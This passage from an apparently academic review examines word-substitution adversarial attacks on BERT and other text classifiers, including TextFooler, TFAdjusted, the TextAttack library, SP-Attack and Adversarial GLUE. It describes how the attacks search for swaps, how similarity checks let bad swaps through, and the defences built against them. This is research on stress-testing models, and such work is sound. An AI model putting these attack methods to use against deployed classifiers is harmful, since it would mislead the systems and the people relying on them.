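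Morris and colleagues argue that this wording makes attacks that swap words look better than they are. Two sentences that share most of their words are similar in an obvious sense, even if their meanings differ. A judge could fairly call the sentence about the "sappy motorbike" similar to the original, because it keeps ten of its thirteen words, but could hardly say that the changes preserve its meaning.

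The argument is convincing, but Morris and colleagues did not try both questions on the same texts. Jin and colleagues took their MR sentences from an attack on an LSTM and used two university-educated judges per task who had passed a test. Highlighting the changed words may also have made the later judges stricter, because it drew attention to differences an ordinary reader might overlook.

### TFAdjusted

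Having found that the automatic checks let through too many bad swaps, Morris and colleagues used human judgments to reset them. They called the result TFAdjusted. It searches in the same way as TextFooler but has stricter constraints, which they set in three steps:

1. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence. From the answers, they chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two word embeddings.
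2. With that threshold in place, they generated altered texts at five minimum levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had people rate 100 texts at each level. At 0.98, people on average agreed that the meaning was the same.
3. They added LanguageTool, which rejects any swap that introduces an error it can detect. It has trouble with MR, whose sentences are all in lower case.

The word threshold is much tighter than the 0.5 in TextFooler's code. For vectors of length 1, a minimum cosine similarity c is the same as a maximum distance:

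distance = √(2 − 2c)

A threshold of 0.5 allows a distance of up to 1, while 0.9 allows only 0.45. TFAdjusted's sentence threshold cannot be compared with TextFooler's this way because TFAdjusted uses a different encoder, a version of BERT trained to judge similarity. Hauser and colleagues later questioned whether even high sentence similarity ensures the same meaning.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler (%) | Success, TFAdjusted (%) |
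|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1 | 14.8 |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Workers also found the texts harder to spot, and their accuracy on MR dropped from 69.2% to 58.8%. The Yelp texts still averaged slightly below the threshold of 4.

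TextFooler's success rates on the three sentiment datasets exactly match those calculated from Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, so they probably weren't measured in a new run. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's search and constraints on MR for another experiment, the attack succeeded 91.1% of the time. The fall is therefore real, and on MR it may be slightly larger than the table shows.

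### Which check does the work

Morris and colleagues removed the constraints one at a time to find out which mattered most. The table gives TFAdjusted's success rate without each one.

| Dataset | No grammar checker (%) | No sentence threshold (%) | No word threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 15.0 | 45.0 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 5.8 | 22.9 | 74.6 |
| MR | 11.6 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| SNLI | 9.0 | 31.2 | 69.8 |
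| MNLI | 15.4 | 44.4 | 82.7 |

The word threshold accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success rate, and the grammar checker for very little. Without the word threshold, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even though the sentence threshold of 0.98 still applied. One likely reason the sentence threshold had so little effect is the length of the reviews. Morris (2020) observes in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that a single swap changes the similarity score less in a longer text.

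That paper also points out that the sentence encoder is itself a model and can make mistakes. In one example, the premise is that two bearded men are sitting side by side, and the attack changes the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The victim model correctly changes its answer to "contradiction". If the encoder still rates the two hypotheses as similar, the attack counts as a success, though only the encoder was wrong. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example.

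Morris measured how often this can happen by attacking the similarity models directly. The program replaced at least three words in a sentence with antonyms and counted how often the similarity score stayed above the threshold. An ordinary synonym attack with the same threshold succeeded more than twice as often. Morris infers that most successful attacks may expose real errors in the victim. But nobody read the ordinary attack's successes, so some of the swaps may have changed the meaning, and three antonyms change a sentence more drastically than one bad synonym does.

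Morris also cites the earlier re-test as showing that people found the meaning preserved about 65% of the time. That figure seems to be TextFooler's average score of 3.28 divided by 5, which is not the share of texts that people judged to have kept their meaning. If every text had scored exactly 3, the same calculation would give 60%, even though people had not agreed that any text kept its meaning.

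### The attacks that survive

Morris and colleagues conclude that NLP models are relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks when the attacks must preserve meaning and grammar. Some attacks still succeed. For example, BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but called it positive when TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films", even though the sentence was still negative.

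TFAdjusted's success rate misses some such errors, because strict thresholds reject good swaps along with bad ones. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts on MR. TextFooler succeeded in nine and TFAdjusted in one. Several of TextFooler's nine successes are clearly unfair, such as changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". But in another, "this could be a passable date film" became "this could be a presentable date film", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive. The two versions are about equally lukewarm, so this looks like a real error, but TFAdjusted found no attack on that review that met its constraints.

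Morris and colleagues could have estimated more directly how often TextFooler finds a meaning-preserving error, by multiplying its success rate by the share of its outputs that preserve meaning. They say that a text preserves meaning if its average rating is at least 4, but they report only the average over all texts. Without that share, we can only place the true rate for TextFooler's search somewhere between the two columns of the table, probably much nearer the lower one on Yelp, where judges rated the original attack worst.

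The human ratings also cover only English sentiment datasets. Morris and colleagues applied the resulting thresholds to SNLI and MNLI without asking anyone to judge the altered pairs, even though a small change in meaning matters more in entailment than in sentiment. They acknowledge that their constraints are not best for every situation and that some attackers could work with fewer or looser ones. They also leave open how robust BERT would be to whole-sentence paraphrases that strictly preserve meaning.

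### Training on better examples

If many of TextFooler's texts have the wrong label, training on them should make a model less accurate. Morris and colleagues attacked the 9,595 training sentences of MR. TextFooler produced 7,382 altered texts and TFAdjusted produced 825. They added each set separately to the original data and trained BERT on the result from five random starting points. TextFooler's texts slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, and TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. TextFooler's set was about nine times the size of TFAdjusted's, so the quality of the texts may not be the only reason for the difference.

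Neither set made BERT noticeably harder to attack. Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit, but Jin and colleagues had reported one. The results varied so much between starting points that Morris and colleagues suspect Jin and colleagues trained one model per dataset and got lucky.

A different training method had a clearer effect. In *TextAttack*, the paper that introduced the library, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) trained an LSTM on 3,000 film-review sentences. They replaced the training texts with attacked versions, which they regenerated periodically as the model changed. Training against TextFooler raised the model's accuracy under that attack from 2.2% to 29.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary sentences from 77.3% to 61.9%. Longer training against DeepWordBug's misspellings raised accuracy under that attack from 23.5% to 44.7%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary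 sentences by only four points. Wrong labels on some of the word-swapped sentences would explain the difference, which matches what Michel and colleagues saw in translation, but the two attacks also differ in other ways.

### Separating the search from the constraints

Jin and colleagues had reported higher success rates for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack. TextFooler uses a different search method and also accepts looser synonyms, with a minimum word similarity of 0.5 compared with the genetic attack's 0.75. Either difference could explain the higher success rates.

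The TextAttack library lets researchers change one without the other. It builds every attack from four parts:

- a goal function, which decides whether the model's output counts as a success;
- a transformation, which proposes changes, such as swapping a word for a neighbour in an embedding space;
- a set of constraints, which rejects some of the proposed changes;
- a search method, which decides which of the remaining changes to try and keep.

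In these terms, TextFooler and the genetic attack have the same goal and the same transformation. They differ in their constraints and their search. Morris and colleagues combined each search with each of two sets of constraints and attacked BERT on 1,000 MR sentences:

| Constraints | Search | Success (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1 | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0 | 3,226 |
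| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's | 10.6 | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0 | 4,432 |

The genetic search succeeded more often than TextFooler's under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's higher published success rate came from its looser constraints. The genetic search needed about 42 times as many queries under the loose constraints and 164 times as many under the strict ones. Its advantage under the strict constraints amounts to roughly a dozen sentences, which could be chance. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by about 80 points, compared with at most four for changing the search.

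Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, extended the comparison to more searches, datasets and sources of words. A search cannot simply try everything. If each of W words has T possible replacements, the number of altered texts is

(T + 1)^W − 1

which for 20 words with ten replacements each is about 7 × 10²⁰. Beam search, one of the methods they tested, tries every allowed single swap, keeps the best few versions, and then tries every further swap on each of those. The table gives success rates against BERT on MR, where the beam search kept eight versions at a time.

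| Search | Embedding neighbours (%) | HowNet (%) | WordNet (%) | Average queries with WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's word ranking | 17.0 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 40 |
| Beam search | 21.8 | 81.2 | 65.8 | 303 |
| Genetic | 21.8 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8 | 82.4 | 65.4 | 2,078 |

The genetic search again beat TextFooler's search, but beam search did about as well as the genetic search with fewer queries. Across all their tests, Yoo and colleagues found that beam search and particle swarm were the most successful. They recommended a ranking like TextFooler's for long texts or when time is short.

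Their comparison between searches is fair because every search in a column follows the same rules, but the columns are harder to compare with each other. Yoo and colleagues set a minimum word similarity of 0.9 only for embedding neighbours, assuming that words from HowNet and WordNet are already similar in meaning. That assumption is generous to HowNet, which offers "ham" as a substitute for "pie". For HowNet they also relied on BERTScore, a word-by-word similarity measure that Morris found to be a weaker safeguard than TextFooler's sentence encoder. Nobody judged the altered texts, and some of HowNet's 80% success rate probably comes from substitutions that changed the meaning.

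TextAttack started with 16 published attacks and now has 24, according to its documentation. The version released in August 2026 still comes with advice not to compare these attacks directly, because their constraints differ, and to use thresholds based on human judgments. Its ready-made attacks include TextFooler but not TFAdjusted, so users who want the stricter version have to assemble it themselves.

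## Why most word swaps fail to keep the meaning, 2021 and 2022

Morris and colleagues had asked people to judge whole texts from two attacks. The ratings showed that the meaning often changed, but not how many of the swaps were bad or where the bad ones came from. In 2021, Hauser and colleagues had people judge individual swaps from four attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. They concluded that 96% to 99% of these attacks' successes did not preserve meaning. In a 2022 paper, revised in 2023, Chiang and Lee traced the bad swaps to the attacks' word lists and to the automatic checks that should have rejected them.

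### Judging one swap at a time

Hauser and colleagues ran the four attacks against BERT on AG News and on Yelp reviews of up to 80 words. From each attack they took 100 pairs of original and replacement words and showed them to crowd workers without context. They showed another 100 swaps per attack inside 11-word fragments, with the change highlighted, and asked workers to rate the statement "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

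| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Swaps rated above 5 in context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24 |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7 |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3 |

A rating of 5 means only "somewhat agree", and every average is below the neutral 4. PWWS's rating drops the most when workers see the context, because its dictionary synonyms often belong to a different sense of the word. BAE is rated lowest even though TextAttack's version of it requires a sentence similarity of 0.936, the strictest such check among the four attacks.

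In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, presumably because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues therefore added a warning with an example. To catch careless workers, they also mixed in test pairs, such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who gave strange answers. But they used the test pairs only for words without context. For the fragments, the only check was to reject anyone who rated five fragments in less than a minute.

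The pass mark for the fragments was also fairly demanding. Each score is the average of five workers' ratings, so a swap that four of them "somewhat agree" with and one is neutral about gets 4.8 and fails. The figure of 24 swaps out of 100 also comes from a small sample, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. Neither problem could turn 3% or 7% into a majority, but the exact figure for TextFooler matters for the next step.

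### From single swaps to whole texts

Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues call an attacked text valid if every swap in it preserves the meaning, judged by a minimum rating such as 5. Let p(i) be the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, and let q be the share of single swaps that pass. The estimated share of valid attacks is then

p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

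For TextFooler q is 0.24. A text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has 0.24 × 0.24 = 5.8%, and a text with three has 1.4%. The total therefore depends mostly on how many attacks change only one or two words. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on the training data, 11% of its successes on AG News were of this kind. Even if all of those had changed a single word, the total could not exceed

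0.11 × 24% + 0.89 × 1.4% = 3.9%

On Yelp the share was 26%, which gives a ceiling of 7.3%. Hauser and colleagues' own estimates are around 4% for TextFooler, slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The range of 96% to 99% comes from these estimates.

The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent, but they are not. If good swaps tend to occur together, more texts will be valid than the formula predicts. Suppose every text had three swaps and 24% of all swaps were good. Independence would make 1.4% of the texts valid, but if each text's swaps were either all good or all bad, 24% would be valid.

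Hauser and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think their estimate is, if anything, too generous. They expect readers to be stricter about a sentence with several changes, even if each change would pass alone. They also point out that every attack except PWWS favours similarity when it picks the final swap, so the final swap tends to be milder than the earlier ones.

This second argument holds for longer attacks. If the final swap had a 40% chance of passing and the one before it 8%, the average would still be 24%, but the chance that both pass would be 3.2% instead of 5.8%. The argument has the opposite effect for one-word attacks, because their only swap is also their final one and so should pass more often than average. Since one-word attacks account for much of the total, the estimate may well be too low.

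### Attacks that change only one word

The values of p(i) also vary a great deal between datasets. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, published in *Expert Systems* in 2025, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) measured the share of successful attacks on BERT that changed just one word. For TextFooler, the share was 17.0% on AG News and 49.2% on MR, a dataset of film-review sentences. For BAE, it was 35.8% on AG News and 66.6% on MR.

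If q is still 0.24, one-word attacks alone would make 4.1% of TextFooler's successes valid on AG News and 11.8% on MR. If all the other attacks had changed two words, the totals would be 8.9% and 14.7%. Xu and colleagues counted only texts whose similarity to the original was above 0.8, which probably raised the share of one-word attacks by removing heavily altered texts. Nobody has measured q on MR. Still, the claim that 96% of TextFooler's successes fail seems specific to longer texts, and about 85% to 90% is more plausible for single sentences. For BAE, the mix of lengths hardly matters because the formula gives at most 3% when q is 0.03.

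Xu and colleagues then built an attack, SP-Attack, that changes one word and does not look for synonyms at all. For each word w in the model's vocabulary, they define

κ(w) = share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when w replaces one of their words

For AG News, computing κ for the whole vocabulary took 197 hours on a graphics processor. The word "Linux" could change BERT's answer on 49% of the news items. SP-Attack tries the 50 words with the highest κ at every position in a text, and chooses among the successful versions by similarity and fluency. Under the same 0.8 similarity limit, it succeeded on 82.7% of AG News items and 93.5% of MR sentences, compared with 65.2% and 72.4% for TextFooler.

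Some of these swaps can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label, while others can change both. Replacing a word in a football report with "Linux" makes the phrase nonsensical, so the text would fail Hauser and colleagues' test, but the report is still about sport and BERT is wrong to call it technology news. On MR, the words with the highest κ were mostly negative ones such as "never", which can reverse a reviewer's opinion, so the model may be right to change its answer.

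Crowd workers judged 100 texts per dataset that all the compared attacks had altered. They said the original label still applied to 87% of SP-Attack's news items and 93% of its film sentences. For TextFooler, the figures were 80% and 69%. Xu and colleagues may have encouraged workers to say yes by naming the label and asking whether the text belonged to it. But even if the true figure for TextFooler's news items were well below 80%, it would still be many times the 4% to 9% that the formula gives for preserving meaning. Most of these texts are bad paraphrases that still have the right label, so Hauser and colleagues' result cannot show that BERT's changed answers were correct.

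The workers' similarity ratings are harder to interpret, because the two workers who rated each text chose the same score only 31% of the time on AG News and 42% on MR. On a scale of 1 to 5, SP-Attack averaged 3.47 on AG News and 4.02 on MR, while TextFooler averaged 3.40 and 3.93. Differences this small mean little when the workers disagree so often, but one arbitrary word seems to change the meaning about as much as TextFooler's supposed synonyms do.

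### Where to set the thresholds

Hauser and colleagues agree with Morris and colleagues that the attacks' constraints are too loose, but object to how the latter tightened them. Morris and colleagues set their thresholds for word and sentence similarity where people agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. In Hauser and colleagues' data, people are more likely to accept a swap as both similarity scores rise, but they also accept some swaps with much lower scores. Thresholds as high as TFAdjusted's exclude these swaps.

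That is true, but any lower threshold also allows more bad swaps, which the attack's search tends to select. The disagreement makes little difference to the conclusion, because Hauser and colleagues' milder settings also eliminate most of the attacks.

They first required a word similarity of at least 0.5, as in TextFooler's code, from the three attacks that had no such rule.

| Attack | AG News, original (%) | AG News, with word limit (%) | Yelp, original (%) | Yelp, with word limit (%) |
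|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 65.0 | 16.4 | 92.2 | 33.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4 | 20.7 | 93.5 | 49.5 |
| BAE | 14.3 | 0.3 | 31.5 | 0.4 |

When TextFooler's sentence-encoder check was changed to compare each new version with the original text, with both thresholds unchanged, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Removing the original check had raised the rates only to 88.8% and 91.4%, so that check had almost no effect. With minimum similarities of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, TextFooler succeeded on 7.5% of AG News items and 11.1% of Yelp reviews, not far from TFAdjusted's results.

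### Rare words and a defence

Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler tends to fool BERT by replacing common words with rare ones. The median word it removed from AG News items had occurred 736 times in the training data, and the median replacement 18 times. On Yelp the medians were 4,240 and 19. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, had found the same kind of gap in attacks on several types of model, and used it to detect altered texts. BERT-Attack's replacements were more common, with a median of 344 occurrences on AG News, perhaps because its loose constraints let it use common words with a different meaning.

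If unfamiliar words are the problem, a model that has seen more of them should do better. Hauser and colleagues' defence has two steps:

1. During training, a program copies each text, replaces up to 40% of its words with random neighbours from the embedding space, and adds the copy with its original label. It picks the words that matter most to the model and prefers the less similar neighbours.
2. When the trained model receives a text to classify, the program makes eight copies, replaces 40% of the words in each at random, and adds up the model's outputs for all eight.

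The first step lowered TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. The second lowered it to 3.9% and 4.4%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one percentage point.

The figures for the second step overstate the protection, because Hauser and colleagues measured how many texts still fooled the model after TextFooler had found them by attacking it without that step. They admit that a real attacker would query the whole system, and that they do not know how well it would resist. They also concede that replacing 40% of a text's words stretches the idea of a legitimate input, but they consider it necessary because the attacks are allowed to change that much.

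They take the defence's success as further evidence that the attacks work by feeding the model bad data. It may also be evidence that the attacked texts kept their original labels. On AG News, the second step restored the right answer for 92% of the TextFooler attacks that had got past the first. Its random swaps cannot repair a text whose topic has changed, so most of these texts must still have kept enough of their original topic for the model to recognise. If so, BERT's errors were real, even if the English was poor.

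### Synonyms in the wrong sense

Chiang and Lee examined the words themselves, starting with PWWS. PWWS uses WordNet, a dictionary that lists a word's senses separately, each with its own synonyms. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and its only synonym in that sense is "commend". In another sense, to push for something, its synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". PWWS pools the synonyms from every sense, so it may produce "I highly urge it".

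To find out how often this happens, they took 4,140 AG News items in which PWWS's swaps had fooled BERT. A program identified the sense of each original word from its context, and they checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense. Of 26,600 swaps, 20.2% matched the sense in use, 75.4% matched a different sense, and 3.8% only changed the form of the word, such as a verb's tense. In one item, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos". In another, the headline "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides".

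Programs that identify word senses make mistakes, and a synonym from a neighbouring sense is sometimes acceptable. An appendix to the same paper gives slightly different shares for this attack, 16.2% and 73.2%. But Hauser and colleagues' workers approved only 13% of PWWS's swaps in context, so Chiang and Lee's 20% does not look too low.

They then examined attacks that take candidate replacements from word embeddings or from BERT. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in AG News items, they collected the top 30 candidates from each source and sorted them using WordNet.

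| Average number among 30 candidates | Adjusted word embeddings | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other forms of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Other words | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

One item concerned a private team planning a space flight. The embeddings gave "soldier", "undercover" and "clandestine", among others, as replacements for "private", and "appliance", "computers" and "chore" for "team". When "private" was hidden, BERT predicted "google", "facebook" and "baltimore" in its place.

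The counts are low partly because most English words don't have 30 synonyms. Zang and colleagues had found only about three WordNet candidates per word in film reviews, even counting every sense of the word. If an attack takes 30 or 50 candidates per word, most of them therefore won't be synonyms.

Chiang and Lee regard the "other words" as mostly invalid, meaning that they do not preserve the original meaning. They did not ask people to rate these swaps, and Hauser and colleagues' human ratings suggest that many are acceptable. In TextFooler's successful attacks on AG News, 90.9% of the swaps were "other words", while synonyms and changed word forms together made up 9.1%. Yet workers approved 24% of TextFooler's swaps in Hauser and colleagues' sample, which also included Yelp. Unless the samples differ greatly, people must have accepted many words that WordNet does not list as synonyms.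 WordNet is a reasonable test for PWWS, which draws on it, but too strict for TextFooler. Human ratings are a better measure of TextFooler's swaps, and most of them still fail by that measure.

### Why the checks let bad swaps through

A poor candidate list would do no harm if the constraints removed the bad words, so Chiang and Lee tested three of these checks.

The first check rejects any word whose embedding is not similar enough to the original's. Chiang and Lee mixed right-sense synonyms with one other kind of word at a time and measured how well a similarity threshold separated the two. Suppose a threshold accepts 8 of 10 right-sense synonyms and 6 of 10 wrong-sense ones. Its recall, the share of right-sense synonyms it accepts, is 8/10. Its precision, the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, is 8/14. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.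 The area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted for every threshold, summarises how well the check works. A perfect check scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 if there are equal numbers of both kinds of word.

| Right-sense synonyms compared with | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
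| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The check removes antonyms almost perfectly, as expected from the adjusted embeddings. It barely distinguishes right senses from wrong ones, because the distance between two words, such as "urge" and "recommend", is the same in every sentence.

The second check, the sentence encoder, does take the sentence into account. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten of the words that TextFooler had attacked in each news item, using one kind of replacement at a time, and used the encoder to score each result's similarity to the original. Average scores were almost the same for right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms, and close to both for antonyms. Even when the replacements were random common words, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.8 or higher, while many attacks use thresholds of about 0.85 or lower. The scores for different kinds of swap overlapped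 so much that no threshold could separate good swaps from bad ones.

Two general-purpose encoders, one smaller than the first encoder and one larger, behaved similarly to it. Two others, trained on human similarity ratings, were better at separating antonyms from synonyms. Chiang and Lee describe the word-sense results for one of these two, and it still could not distinguish right senses from wrong ones. They suggest that most encoders never learn to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words, which are the pairs these attacks produce.

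The third check is LanguageTool, the grammar checker in TFAdjusted. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. It reported none in an item where "Michael Phelps won the gold medal" had become "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal".

### What this means for TFAdjusted

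TFAdjusted combines a high word-similarity threshold with the grammar checker LanguageTool. The area of 0.433 in the table means that other forms of a word tend to score as more similar to it than its true synonyms do. Raising the threshold to 0.9 therefore favours changes such as "vote" to "voted", and the checker misses many of the resulting errors.

Chiang and Lee found the effect in TFAdjusted's successful attacks on AG News. Of 1,227 swaps, 4% were synonyms in the right sense and 43% only changed the form of a word, compared with 5% for TextFooler. For example, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted", and "turmoil in world oil market" became "turmoil in world oil marketed".

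This helps explain two of Morris and colleagues' results. Removing the grammar checker hardly changed TFAdjusted's success rate, which makes sense if the checker missed many of the errors. And people may have rated TFAdjusted's texts well for preserving meaning partly because a word with the wrong ending is still the same word. However, Morris and colleagues collected those ratings on sentiment datasets, while Chiang and Lee counted TFAdjusted's swaps only on AG News.

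Their finding is consistent with the conclusion that BERT is fairly robust to proper synonym swaps. TFAdjusted's success rates of 5% to 15% were supposed to cover only grammatical changes, so a checker that caught more errors would lower them further. But the finding shows that the remaining successes often come from the classifier's failure to cope with a wrong word ending, which Chiang and Lee accept as a weakness. People who are typing quickly or writing in a second language make such errors too, so this weakness may matter more in practice than one exposed only by synonym swaps.

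### Attacking the checks themselves

Chiang and Lee replaced words at random instead of searching for the replacements most likely to fool the encoder. An attack does search, and with every altered text it tries, the constraint may wrongly accept one that changes the meaning. Morris raised this concern about second-order adversarial examples in 2020. When two sitting men become two standing women in one example, the sentence encoder gives a similarity of 0.93, which is above the threshold of 0.88 in TextFooler's code.

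Morris compared two similarity models by running two attacks at a range of thresholds. One attacked each similarity model by swapping in at least three antonyms, and the other was an ordinary synonym attack on BERT. Morris scaled each attack's successes by their maximum and plotted one set against the other, so the area under the curve lies between 0 and 1. The area is high if some threshold lets most of the synonym attacks through and still stops most of the antonym attacks.

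| Dataset | Sentence encoder | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.730 | 0.590 |
| SST-2 | 0.423 | 0.290 |
| MR | 0.383 | 0.382 |

The sentence encoder did at least as well as BERTScore everywhere, and Morris calls it an effective constraint. That seems generous for the two sentiment datasets, because an area below 0.5 means that the antonym attacks approach their maximum faster than the synonym attacks do as the threshold loosens. Morris also found, more reassuringly, that synonym attacks succeeded over twice as often as antonym attacks, but this compares absolute numbers, which also depend on how hard it is to find three suitable antonyms in a short sentence.

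BERTScore's poor result was a surprise, because it had done better than the other model in a simpler test, where Morris replaced some words in SNLI sentences with either synonyms or antonyms and measured how well each model could tell the two apart. Morris suggests that BERTScore may be good at detecting one or two changed words but worse when there are more. A similarity model that does well on a fixed set of sentence pairs may still be a poor filter for an attack.

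Chiang and Lee recommend testing constraints on the strange sentences that attacks produce, and having people check the candidate words before anyone relies on them. They also suggest that attacks using WordNet identify the right sense of a word first. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) uses large language models to find better replacements. It also criticises attacks for changing words inside names, as TextFooler did when it turned the company Federal Mogul into "Canada Mogul". Both human judges and GPT-4 rated the new method's texts well above those of earlier attacks.

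## What human readers make of attacked text, 2021 to 2023

Hauser and colleagues had people judge individual word swaps, then used those judgments to estimate how many attacked texts keep their meaning. Between 2021 and 2023, three other studies showed people whole attacked texts and asked them to label the texts or judge how natural they sounded. TextFooler looks much better in these studies in one respect, because readers usually gave its texts the original label.

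### The construction of Adversarial GLUE

The early surveys had criticized the field's lack of a benchmark. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), a different team from the Wang and colleagues who surveyed the field in 2019, built one in *Adversarial GLUE* using five GLUE tasks. SST-2 covers sentiment, and MNLI and the much smaller RTE cover entailment. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in QNLI it judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

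Five of their 14 attack methods change words: TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, SememePSO and the team's own CompAttack, which combines typos with word swaps. Three, including Iyyer and colleagues' paraphrase network, rephrase sentences. Two add a distraction, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". The other four are collections of examples that people wrote or designed, including Jia and Liang's added sentences.

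The eight methods that change words or rephrase sentences had to pass four filters:

1. **Transfer.** The attack works against one of three models, a BERT, a RoBERTa or a group of RoBERTas. The altered text stays in only if it also fools the other two.
2. **Size.** A program discards texts in which a word-level attack changed more than 15% of the words. For rephrased sentences, it keeps those most similar to the original by BERTScore.
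3. **Agreement.** Five crowd workers label each remaining text, and at least four must choose the same label.
4. **Label.** The label they choose must be the original one.

Wang and colleagues did not filter the examples from the other six methods, because they considered them valid by definition or already checked by people. These make up 35% of the 4,978 test examples. Some are new sentences rather than altered texts, such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying", which comes from a template that tests whether a model follows the order of events.

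### What the figure of 90% counts

The filters cut TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 from 95.38% to 8.97% and left all eight attacks below 11% on every task. Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the generated examples either change the meaning or mislead human readers.

But the first two filters removed most of those examples before anyone had read them. A text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be a fair test of BERT. Out of every 1,000 successful TextFooler attacks on SST-2, 636 failed to fool the other models and another 111 changed too many words, which left 254 for people to read. The workers disagreed too much about 106 of these and agreed on a different label for 54, so human review removed 160 of the 254, or 63%.

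The table gives the same calculation for each task, averaged over the five word-level attacks.

| Task | Removed automatically (%) | Rejected by people (%) | Kept (%) | Rejected, as a share of those people read (%) | Estimate for unaltered texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.6 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 53 | 9 |
| MNLI | 80.8 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 71 | 25 |
| RTE | 77.4 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 58 | 15 |
| QNLI | 82.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 70 | 15 |
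| QQP | 84.7 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 68 | 14 |

Wang and colleagues say that 60% to 80% of the examples were removed automatically, slightly less than in their detailed figures. Across all five tasks, people read about a fifth of the examples and rejected 63% of those. Too few workers agreed on a label for about 40% of the texts they read, and they agreed on a new label for about 23%.

The last column estimates how many unaltered texts would fail the same test. If each worker labels a text correctly with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least four out of five are right is

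p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

The workers labelled 89.2% of unaltered SST-2 sentences correctly, and at that accuracy about 9% of those sentences would be rejected. On MNLI they were right 80.4% of the time, and about a quarter of the unaltered pairs would be rejected. These estimates are rough because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult texts. Even so, the attacks clearly made the right label harder to recognise, though by less than the raw rejection rates suggest.

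The 63% figure can't be applied to all successful attacks either, because the automatic filters changed the mix of texts that people saw. If an attack changes the correct answer, all three models should change theirs, so the transfer filter is more likely to keep texts whose correct label has changed. The limit on the number of changed words probably has the opposite effect.

The overall removal rate can hide how differently people judge two attacks. On SST-2, automatic filters and human readers together removed 90.0% of TextBugger's examples, nearly the same share as for TextFooler. But the automatic filters alone removed 87.3%, and people rejected only 22% of the TextBugger texts they read, compared with 63% for TextFooler. People can evidently understand most of TextBugger's misspelled words.

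The examples that survive keep their label, but the attack sometimes changes their meaning. In one QQP pair, SememePSO replaced "influenced" with "infected" in the question "What people who you've never met have influenced your life the most?" The benchmark still labels the result as equivalent to a question about who has had the greatest influence on your life.

### The first scores on the benchmark

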